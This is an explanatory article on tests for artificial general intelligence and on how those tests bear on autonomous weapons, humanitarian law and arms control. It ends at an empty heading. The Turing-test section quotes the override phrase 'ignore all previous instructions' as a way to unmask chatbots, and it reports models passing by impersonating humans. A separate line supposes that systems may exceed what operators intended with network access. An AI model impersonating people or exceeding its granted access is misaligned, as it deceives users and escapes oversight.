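# Criteria for Artificial General Intelligence and Their Consequences for Autonomous Weapons and Arms Control

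## What is being classified

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system with roughly human competence across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Researchers usually contrast it with narrow AI, which is competent at one task or a small family of tasks, and with superintelligence, which surpasses the best humans in nearly every field. They have proposed a number of tests for telling AGI from narrow AI, and these set different thresholds. Much of that disagreement has no practical effect until a law, a contract or a treaty imposes duties on "AGI" and somebody has to decide which systems the word covers. Weapons make this harder than most subjects do, because a machine can be very simple and still kill with nobody supervising it, so its range of competence doesn't show how dangerous it is.

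### Narrow, general and superintelligent

Chess programs are the standard example of narrow AI. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2018), a primer for diplomats by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that a chess program cannot play checkers. Even AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that mastered chess, Go and shogi with a single learning algorithm, needed a separately trained version for each game. One reason was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network that learned a new task generally lost its ability to do the old one.

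In 2018, UNIDIR wrote that every existing AI system was narrow. That claim is now dated. A general-purpose model, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots, is one trained system that people use for many tasks, from translation to programming. Whether any such model amounts to AGI depends on the test. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) still classified generative AI as narrow, but it set a high bar by requiring an AGI to be able to do any cognitive task that a human can. UNIDIR expected that a general system might be superhuman in some areas and lag behind people in others, a pattern now known as a jagged profile.

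The best-known definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an intellect significantly superior to humanity in all practical and relevant domains, including scientific creativity and social skills. Bostrom also allowed for "domain-specific" superintelligences, which *AI as IA* (2025) describes as vastly outdoing people in one area but useless outside it. Its examples are AlphaZero and Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. A narrow system can therefore be superintelligent in one sense of the word. The term now has a looser sense too, because an executive order of September 2026 made "Super Intelligence" the US government's preferred term for AI in general (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

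The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud (1997), *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could start an arms race that states would be afraid to join late. Gubrud used the term for systems, conscious or not, that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace people in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations", from running a mine to planning a battle. The term spread independently of that paper. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had worked for him, suggested it around 2002, when Goertzel was looking for a book title. Goertzel heard about the 1997 paper only some years later. He preferred the term to "strong AI", partly because he thought the opposite, "weak AI", was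 too dismissive of Deep Blue. He concedes that no real system will ever be totally general.

The meaning of AGI has since drifted. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence or consciousness. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era". Neither gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out. Better evidence about the models would not necessarily settle whether they are AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the reaction in 2023, when a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. People largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed on whether it counted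 as AGI.

### Four properties under one label

Gubrud's definition combines breadth of knowledge, power at least equal to a brain's, and the ability to take over a person's work. He wrote it because he feared that such machines would harm the chances of peace. The definition mixes generality, performance, machine autonomy and capacity for harm, which are separate properties. Ordinary machines can have some of them without the others.

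Generality is the breadth of tasks that a system can do or learn to do. Performance is how well it does a given task, usually measured against a sample of people. Musser calls pocket calculators superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models general though barely articulate. A chess engine is also superhuman but narrow, because it beats every human player but can only play chess. An early chatbot would attempt a sonnet, a tax question and a game of chess, but do none of them especially well.

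Machine autonomy is the ability to carry out a task without a person directing it at the time. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) found that people use the word "autonomy" for three things: the machine's relationship to its human controller, the machine's complexity, and the kind of decision it takes over. People usually describe the relationship to the controller in terms of a loop. A machine with a human in the loop stops and waits for a person before it continues. A machine with a human on the loop runs by itself while a person watches and can intervene. When the human is out of the loop, nobody can intervene.

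A machine can be autonomous without being intelligent, like a thermostat that runs unsupervised while its owner is away. Intelligence can also exist without autonomy. UNIDIR gives the example of a chess grandmaster with tied hands, who may know the winning move but cannot make it. A chess engine that only displays its analysis is in much the same position, and so is a chatbot that produces text only when somebody types a question. The engine does compute its moves without help, however, which is why Scharre and Horowitz consider it meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task. An "autonomous car", for example, may drive itself, but a person still picks the destination.

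People are tempted to give more autonomy to more intelligent systems. UNIDIR held that intelligent systems do not become more autonomous spontaneously, and that people choose to give them more freedom as they improve. This is a fair account of how systems get permission to act, but it is less useful for predicting what they will do, because a capable system with access to a computer network may do more with that access than its operators intended.

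A machine's capacity for harm depends less on its intelligence than on what it can set off. Scharre and Horowitz compare a land mine with a toaster. Both use very simple mechanical switches and operate with humans out of the loop once someone has activated them, but their risks are very different. Software with no explosive attached can still cause harm through the people who act on its output, so the danger of a chatbot depends partly on who reads it. Gospel, an Israeli system that evaluates buildings, tunnels and other infrastructure as possible targets, is a severe example. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) reports that Israel has likened it to a glorified Excel sheet. Even if that is a fair description of the software's intelligence, it doesn't reduce the danger to people inside the buildings on its list.

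### Four example systems

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention, though some definitions include further requirements. The four examples below differ in how much a person still does and in how general the software is. Militaries already have weapons of the first two kinds. The other two, which use a general-purpose model, are hypothetical combinations of existing parts.

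The radar-hunting munition is modelled on the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, which is something between a drone and a missile. A crew launches the Harpy towards an area, where it circles until it detects a radar's emissions and then dives on the source. Wood and colleagues place it among weapons that select the final target within limits that people set in advance. Other loitering munitions leave the attack to an operator, so SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) distinguishes loitering munitions with autonomous engagement from those without.

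The ship defence is modelled on the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots at incoming missiles at close range. In its automatic mode, it detects, tracks and fires by itself while a sailor supervises. Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler explained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations* (2014) that such modes are meant to keep a ship from being overwhelmed by several threats at once. Horowitz (2016) wrote that more than two dozen militaries besides that of the United States had close-in weapons of this type.

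The target-proposing model is a general-purpose model that analyzes drone footage, intercepted messages and other intelligence and lists proposed targets. A person approves or rejects each target before anyone fires. The most similar publicly reported systems are Gospel and Lavender, both Israeli. Lavender ranks individual people by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat. Both systems are purpose-built, whereas the model in this example could also do other work, such as writing a logistics report.

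The swarm-directing model is a general-purpose model with a broad goal and control of a group of armed drones. It divides up the search, selects the targets and orders the attacks without a person approving any of these steps. Wood and colleagues think that AI-enabled swarms may not be far off, and they describe work on "full mission autonomy", in which a system receives a goal and makes its own plan. The German firm Helsing, for instance, has tested software that flew a Gripen fighter in practice combat against a piloted one, with a human on board to supervise. That software learned air combat in simulation and, unlike the swarm-directing model, is not general-purpose.

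### The rules these systems meet

Debates about autonomous weapons often focus on three rules of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and forbids them to direct attacks at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians.

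A weapons review applies the law before a weapon reaches the battlefield. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own review, and no international body checks the result. The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews its new weapons as a matter of policy. Reviewers assess a particular weapon and its expected uses, which is manageable for a munition that homes in on radars but much harder for a model that people can put to new uses by writing new instructions.

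The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 framework treaty with separate protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons, including incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its member states meet in Geneva and work by consensus, so even one government can hold up a decision. They have discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems since 2014. UNIDIR wrote its primer for their delegates because it was concerned that rapid progress in AI had left them with different ideas of what machines could already do.

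Arms control is the wider practice by which states agree to limit the weapons they build, hold, deploy or use. Most humanitarian law concerns how people fight, while an arms control agreement can forbid having a weapon at all. The parties usually want a way to check on one another. In 1997, Gubrud recognized that people could easily dismiss a ban on nanotechnology in weapons as unverifiable. He suggested that monitors could instead look for mass production of arms or preparation of the facilities for it, which are easier to inspect than a machine's intelligence.

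Every such rule needs a trigger, the condition that brings its obligations into force. For the weapons review, the trigger is a new weapon, means or method of warfare, regardless of how intelligent it is. A government could use "AGI" in a trigger instead. The question is which policy decisions, if any, should depend on whether a system is generally intelligent.

Wood and colleagues give a reason to answer "none". They want people in policy debates to avoid even the term "AI" as far as possible and to name the particular system they mean, because an objection to one system does not always apply to another. For example, facial recognition software may be biased by ethnicity. Software that translates intercepted speech has few problems of that kind, but it may mistake a harmless local expression for a suspicious one. This advice is good for purpose-built systems but harder to follow with general-purpose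 models, because, as Agüera y Arcas told Musser, the set of things one can ask a language model to do "becomes open-ended". A regulator who lists the dangerous functions will have to guess at some of them.

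## Tests that compare a system with human abilities

A regulator who cannot list every dangerous function of a general-purpose model could instead try to measure how general the model is. The obvious comparison is with people, because they are the only example of general intelligence that everybody accepts. Three frameworks published since 2023 compare AI systems with people across a range of mental abilities. The frameworks differ in the abilities they include, the people they use for comparison and the way they combine results, and these choices can determine which of two systems is rated more general.

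### Levels of AGI

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", the oldest of the three frameworks. The researchers started from nine earlier definitions, including Gubrud's, and rejected any requirement about how a machine works inside, such as consciousness or a likeness to the brain. They left out physical tasks because they thought a robot body would make a system more general but was not necessary for AGI. They also judged systems by what they could do, so a system capable of doing a job qualifies even if the law keeps it from doing so.

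The framework is a grid. The rows are levels of performance. One column holds narrow systems, and the other holds systems that can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues chose these examples in 2023:

| Level | Threshold | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
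| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None yet |

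The percentiles refer to adults who already have the relevant skill. For example, a system's English writing is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. To reach a level in the general column, a system has to meet that level's threshold on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some of them.

One model can therefore appear in two cells. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the best language models as Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics, which made them Emerging AGI overall. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) wrongly reports that the models were rated "Competent" narrow AI and not AGI at any level, treating the rating in one cell as the whole rating.

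Autonomy has a separate scale with six levels. At level 0, a person does everything without AI. At level 1, the AI is a tool for minor sub-tasks, like a grammar checker. At level 2, it is a consultant that takes on substantial work, but only when a person asks. It is an equal collaborator at level 3, leads the work with human guidance at level 4 and is a fully autonomous agent at level 5. Morris and colleagues expected the higher levels to become possible as capabilities improved. They thought an Emerging AGI would probably be able to act as a consultant, but that full autonomy would probably require a Virtuoso AGI or a superintelligence. People could still choose less autonomy than a system's abilities would allow.

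These are predictions about when people could use a system successfully. People can still let a much simpler machine run alone, as navies do with the Phalanx in its automatic mode.

The grid is also not yet a test, because Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks that make up generality and declined to say what share of them a system must pass. They guessed that the share would be very high but below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. They wanted a "living" benchmark to which testers would keep adding tasks. This would make a claim of AGI easier to refute than to establish, because a critic only has to find things that people can typically do and the system can't. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that nobody outside the team that wrote the framework certifies the levels. DeepMind therefore has a stake in the ratings, which cover Google's models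 and those of its competitors.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplies the missing list of tasks. It defines an AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. To measure this, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence, which underlies almost all the major intelligence tests. Psychologists built the theory with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as spatial scanning, at the bottom.

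Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten abilities from the theory and gave each a weight of 10%. A system's "AGI Score" is the sum of its weighted scores on the ten abilities, and 100% means AGI.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, English usage | 6 | 10 |
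| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
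| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 a total of 58%, and some later work still uses that figure.

Each ability is divided into narrower ones, each worth a share of the points. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth four points, deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe) two each, and planning and adaptation one each. The adaptation test is a card-sorting task in which the subject must infer an unstated rule from feedback on each attempt. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction and nothing for adaptation.

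Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, which a tester might check by asking a model what it discussed with somebody the day before. People work around this by loading long documents into the context window, the text a model can consider at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", because a strength in working memory hides the lack of long-term storage. They argue that the workaround takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context.

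The framework consists of task descriptions with examples, and anyone can grade a system using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train a model to pass, especially if graders rephrase the questions, as the authors advise. It also means that two careful graders can reach different totals, which is tolerable in research but would be awkward for a law with a threshold of, say, 90%.

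No full scores for 2026 models appear to have come out. As of August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) relied on the original table. The AGI Society found that nobody had directly evaluated GPT-6 Astra on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence. The 57% score is for a 2025 model and is probably too low for current ones. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better with a suitable harness, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100%. He also guessed that 100% would not be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to benchmark.

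Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, estimated in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) that there was a 50% chance of an AI system scoring at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

### Profiles instead of a total

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the Levels of AGI, presented a second DeepMind framework in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). They argued that existing tests, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

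They list ten "faculties". Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and suppressing impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

Both lists draw on research into human cognition but differ a good deal. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the total score. Burnell and colleagues would also measure speed, but they do not count it as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, they list attention and metacognition separately, and they treat scientific and mathematical knowledge as part of memory.

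The protocol has three stages. In the first, testers give the system a broad set of tasks, each aimed at a particular faculty. The tasks should be held out, meaning kept private so that the system cannot learn the answers in training. An independent third party should audit the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in format, because quirks of a format such as multiple choice can raise or lower a score for reasons unrelated to the faculty being tested.

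In the second stage, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to a US high school diploma.

In the third stage, testers calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. A system might beat 95% of people at reasoning and 30% at social cognition, and its "cognitive profile" would show both figures. If a system falls below the human median on even one faculty, Burnell and colleagues expect it to struggle in at least some real situations. A system above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half of the sample on every one. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would want it scrutinized further,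 since no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

So far this is a plan for a test. The published profiles describe hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues say that good benchmarks are scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. A model can also give very different answers when it repeats the same task, so they want each score reported with an estimate of its uncertainty.

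Testers also have to decide what counts as the system. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole product, including any built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together and a bare model may behave differently from the product that people use. The result then depends partly on the tools, which can raise a score without improving the model itself. If a model can look up historical events online, a history quiz no longer measures its memory. Hendrycks and colleagues regard that kind of search as another contortion. A model that saves notes between conversations could therefore earn credit for memory under the first approach and arguably none under the second.

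### Combining ten abilities

The rule for combining scores on different abilities can determine which of two systems counts as more general. For example, system A might score 100% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth, while system B scores 85% on all ten.

| Rule | System A | System B | Can strengths make up for weaknesses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean: add the scores and divide by ten | 90 | 85 | Yes, point for point |
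| Geometric mean: multiply the scores and take the tenth root | 0 | 85 | Partly, but nothing makes up for a zero |
| Minimum: take the lowest score | 0 | 85 | No |

With an arithmetic mean, ten extra points in mathematics raise the overall score as much as ten extra points in memory. A geometric mean responds to proportional changes, so doubling one score cancels out halving another, and extra points in a weak ability raise the overall score more than the same number of points in a strong one. With a minimum, the overall score is the score of the weakest ability.

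The geometric mean is less strict than the example suggests. If A's weakest score rose from 0% to 20%, A's geometric mean would be just over 85%, slightly higher than B's, although B's minimum score would still be much higher than A's.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean flatters uneven systems. He uses a family of averages that contains all three rules:

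M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here the s values are the scores, n is the number of abilities and p sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and approaches the lowest score as p falls towards minus infinity. Fourati's measure is the average of M(p) over all p from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-5 scores 24% instead of 58%, and GPT-4 scores 7% instead of 27%.

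Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 after replacing every zero score with a tiny positive number. Without that replacement, GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make the geometric mean 0%.

He argues for strictness because abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and learning needs durable storage. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, and they warn that a system with a 90% score and no long-term memory storage would be "functionally impaired" by amnesia. They provide the total for convenience and recommend publishing the whole profile alongside it. This is sensible, but headline writers and legislators are most likely to use the single number.

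The case against the strictest rules is also good. Fourati's psychological evidence is mainly that people who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others. That correlation doesn't prove that a machine missing one ability loses the use of the rest. A blind professor would score close to zero on visual processing, so the minimum would also rate her general intelligence close to zero. The best rule depends on what the system is for. If A's missing ability is hearing, it is still the better choice for translating documents, while B is safer for a job that needs all ten abilities.

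The DeepMind frameworks don't add scores into a total, but they still imply rules for combining them. Levels of AGI requires a given performance on "most" tasks, so A might qualify, depending on what share counts as "most", which Morris and colleagues don't specify. Under the benchmark of beating the human median on every faculty, the lowest score decides the result, so A would fail because of a single weakness.

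### Human tests and machine minds

These comparisons assume that tests designed for people also measure something meaningful in machines. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the AI debate about general intelligence has mostly ignored research on human intelligence testing. Hendrycks and colleagues are an exception, since they rely on work on CHC theory by the psychometrician Kevin McGrew, who is one of their co-authors.

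CHC theory is based on patterns in people's test scores. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, so a few well-chosen tests reveal a lot about a person. GPT-5 does not fit this pattern, since it got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. A machine may also pass a test in a different way than people do, for example by having seen the answer in training. For this reason, Morris and colleagues warned that many human tests may lack construct validity for machines, meaning they may not measure the ability they are supposed to.

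*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence of the problem. It tested 18 models on 544 elementary problems, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The problems came in families of four closely related versions. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related versions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. An examiner can usually assume that a person who counts one set of mugs correctly can count the next, but can assume this less safely of a model.

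Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so testing has to start with them. They test many narrow abilities separately to expose workarounds that a broader task might hide, and they usually treat success on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient. They also cite research in which various AI capabilities correlated strongly with the computing power used in training. This gives some support to the idea of a common factor in machines, but it could simply mean that bigger models are better at most things.

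Burnell and colleagues make a more modest claim. They think it likely that some parts of human cognition are irrelevant to machines and that machines will have abilities people lack, such as perceiving the world through lidar. Their framework measures what a system accomplishes, however it does so. For instance, today's models take in text directly instead of seeing it on a page, so the proposed standard is for an AGI to understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it.

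This is a good defence of using human abilities as a checklist, but it doesn't establish that a cognitive profile predicts how a system will perform in practice. Burnell and colleagues accept that researchers still have to demonstrate that connection. They want systems tested separately on the work they will do before anyone deploys them. They also want tests of a system's propensities, such as its willingness to take risks, because a cognitive profile covers only what a system can do.

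### Equal weights and the well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they concede that other weights could be reasonable. Even with equal weights, the result depends on how one divides the mind into abilities. Memory has three entries in their list and therefore 30% of the points. Older versions of CHC theory combined the storage and retrieval of long-term memories, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* notes. If one merges those two entries, averages their scores and weights the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5's score rises from 57% to 61%. Leaving out speed instead, which is not among DeepMind's faculties, would give it 60%.

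The same problem exists inside each ability. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning is a weighted arithmetic mean that includes a zero for adaptation. Fourati calculates that a weighted geometric mean would reduce it to 19%. Changes of a few points hardly matter to a researcher comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5, but they would matter a great deal to a company whose legal duties began at a fixed score.

The three frameworks also compare machines with different groups of people. Morris and colleagues use adults who have the relevant skill, while Burnell and colleagues use a broad sample of adults who finished secondary school. Since most adults can't program, a model that programs like a mediocre beginner could beat more than half of a broad sample on a coding task and still be far below the median programmer.

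The "well-educated adult" of Hendrycks and colleagues is an idealized figure. They explain that a score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every area tested, which is more than a college degree implies. Their sample questions include an integral, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. Many graduates would presumably miss some of these, so a system could score below 100% and still be more versatile than most people. Nobody can say how far below without scores from a large human sample. The sample questions are also specific to English, and Hendrycks and colleagues admit that the questions are not culturally neutral.

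Hendrycks and colleagues defend the standard as a measure of human-level ability, which they separate from economic value and from danger. They list other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including "cyberwarfare AI", which could plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on power grids, financial systems or defence networks, and "pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. Neither definition requires a system to remember past conversations or keep time to music, so a system could meet either one with a low AGI Score.

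## Tests of learning, conversation and work

Anyone who lists human abilities has to decide which ones make up intelligence and how much weight to give each. Other criteria avoid that decision by using an open-ended challenge, such as passing for a person, mastering an unfamiliar game or doing a job, which a system can meet by any method.

### Conversation

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought it absurd to settle whether machines can think by surveying how people use the words, and he replaced the question with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each trying to be taken for the human. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably pick out the person. Turing thought the game could cover almost any field of human endeavour, since the interrogator can ask for a sonnet, a sum or a chess move. Critics have called the test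 too easy, because people are poor judges, or too hard, because the machine has to deceive while the person only has to be honest.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the three-party version of Turing's test with 284 participants, some psychology undergraduates and the rest online workers. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes and then said which was the person. Every language model got instructions to convince the interrogator that it was human, along with some useful background facts. In some games, the instructions also gave it the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The results cover 1,023 games.

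| System | How often interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

A machine passes the Turing test when interrogators do no better than chance at telling it from a person, which would also happen if they weren't trying. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to rule this out, and interrogators usually identified it as the machine. Guessing also cannot explain the result for GPT-4.5 with a persona, because interrogators chose it as the human significantly more often than they chose the real person.

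The interrogators mostly judged how the other party talked. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The best ways to catch a machine were to say something strange or to type a command such as "ignore all previous instructions", but few interrogators tried either. Some correctly identified the person because he or she didn't know something that any AI would know. A model therefore has to hide some of its abilities to pass, even though the test is meant to measure intelligence.

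The result has since held up in Finnish, a smaller language. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) used the test to examine the hypothesis that Finnish language and culture would make imitation harder. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times.

Llama-3.1-405B with a persona passes the Turing test without seeming very general. It is about a year older than GPT-5, which scored only 57 out of 100 on the AGI test by Hendrycks and colleagues. GPT-4o seems general but fails the Turing test. It could program, translate and explain tax law, yet it fooled people no more often than ELIZA, which could do none of these things. Jones and Bergen argue that, whatever its value as a measure of intelligence, the Turing test measures whether a machine can stand in for a person without anyone noticing. That ability is useful for fraud and disinformation,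 even in a system that is good at little else.

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur, has proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" that keeps the judge from Turing's test but does not require deception. In the test, described in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026), the subject is either an AI system or a skilled professional. The subject gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a browser and Zoom. The judge designs several days of work that the subject does not know about in advance. For example, the judge might train the subject as a call centre operator, have it take calls and give it feedback as it works. The system passes if it does the work as well as the professional.

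Ng objects that companies justify claims of imminent AGI by lowering the standard for it. He also argues that developers end up tuning their models, at least indirectly, to any test with fixed questions. A secret task chosen by a judge is harder to prepare for. But a single trial covers only one job, and Ng does not say how many jobs or judges a system would have to face. A purpose-built customer service system could pass if the judge chose a call centre. To measure generality, the test would need many unrelated jobs, which would be expensive because each would take several days and require a professional to do the same work for comparison.

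### Learning

Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, later tried to define intelligence without reference to people at all. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, treat it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, meaning whatever chooses the actions.
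- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, with total rewards limited to 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
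- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. If the shortest program for one environment is 3 bits long and the shortest for another is 10 bits, their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024, so success in the first counts 128 times as much as equal success in the second. Even an agent that excels in only one environment gets little credit overall, unless that environment is extremely simple.

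Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no procedure can find K for every environment. Finding the shortest program would require running all the shorter candidates, but some never finish and there is no general way to tell which. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can approach the answer but never reach it. The paper's practical substitute tests agents on a random sample of simple programs.

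The weighting is also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter base it on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses their focus on decisions across many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. Under this weighting, competence in a hospital ward adds almost nothing to the score because the ward would take a very long program to simulate, while competence at trivial games adds a lot. The formula is a useful statement of what "general" could mean, but no regulator could use it as a test.

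François Chollet, an AI researcher, objects to measuring skill in the first place. A developer can buy skill at almost any task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited practice, and the resulting system may be unable to do anything else. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. Three quantities enter into it:

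- **Priors** are what the system knows before it starts on a task.
- **Experience** is the practice it gets on the task.
- **Generalization difficulty** is how far the situations in the test differ from those it has practised.

A system gets more credit for reaching a given skill level when the difficulty is high, and less when it needed a lot of priors or experience. Suppose two people who have never played chess take ten lessons each. If one then plays much better than the other, Chollet would call that person more intelligent, at least at learning chess. A chess engine that beats both after millions of practice games may have learned much less efficiently than either.

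Chollet's full formula also relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so it is no easier to calculate than Legg and Hutter's. His practical alternative is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles now produced by the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded. The puzzles are designed to make most of what a system already knows useless. They rely only on basic ideas that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and that one shape can be inside another.

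In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version in May 2025. By November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%.

Some of that progress may come from training on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model generate and solve millions of them and then train it on the solutions. The foundation found a hint of this when it tested Google's Gemini 3, whose reasoning included the puzzles' standard numbering of colours although the numbering was not in the prompt.

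### An unfamiliar game

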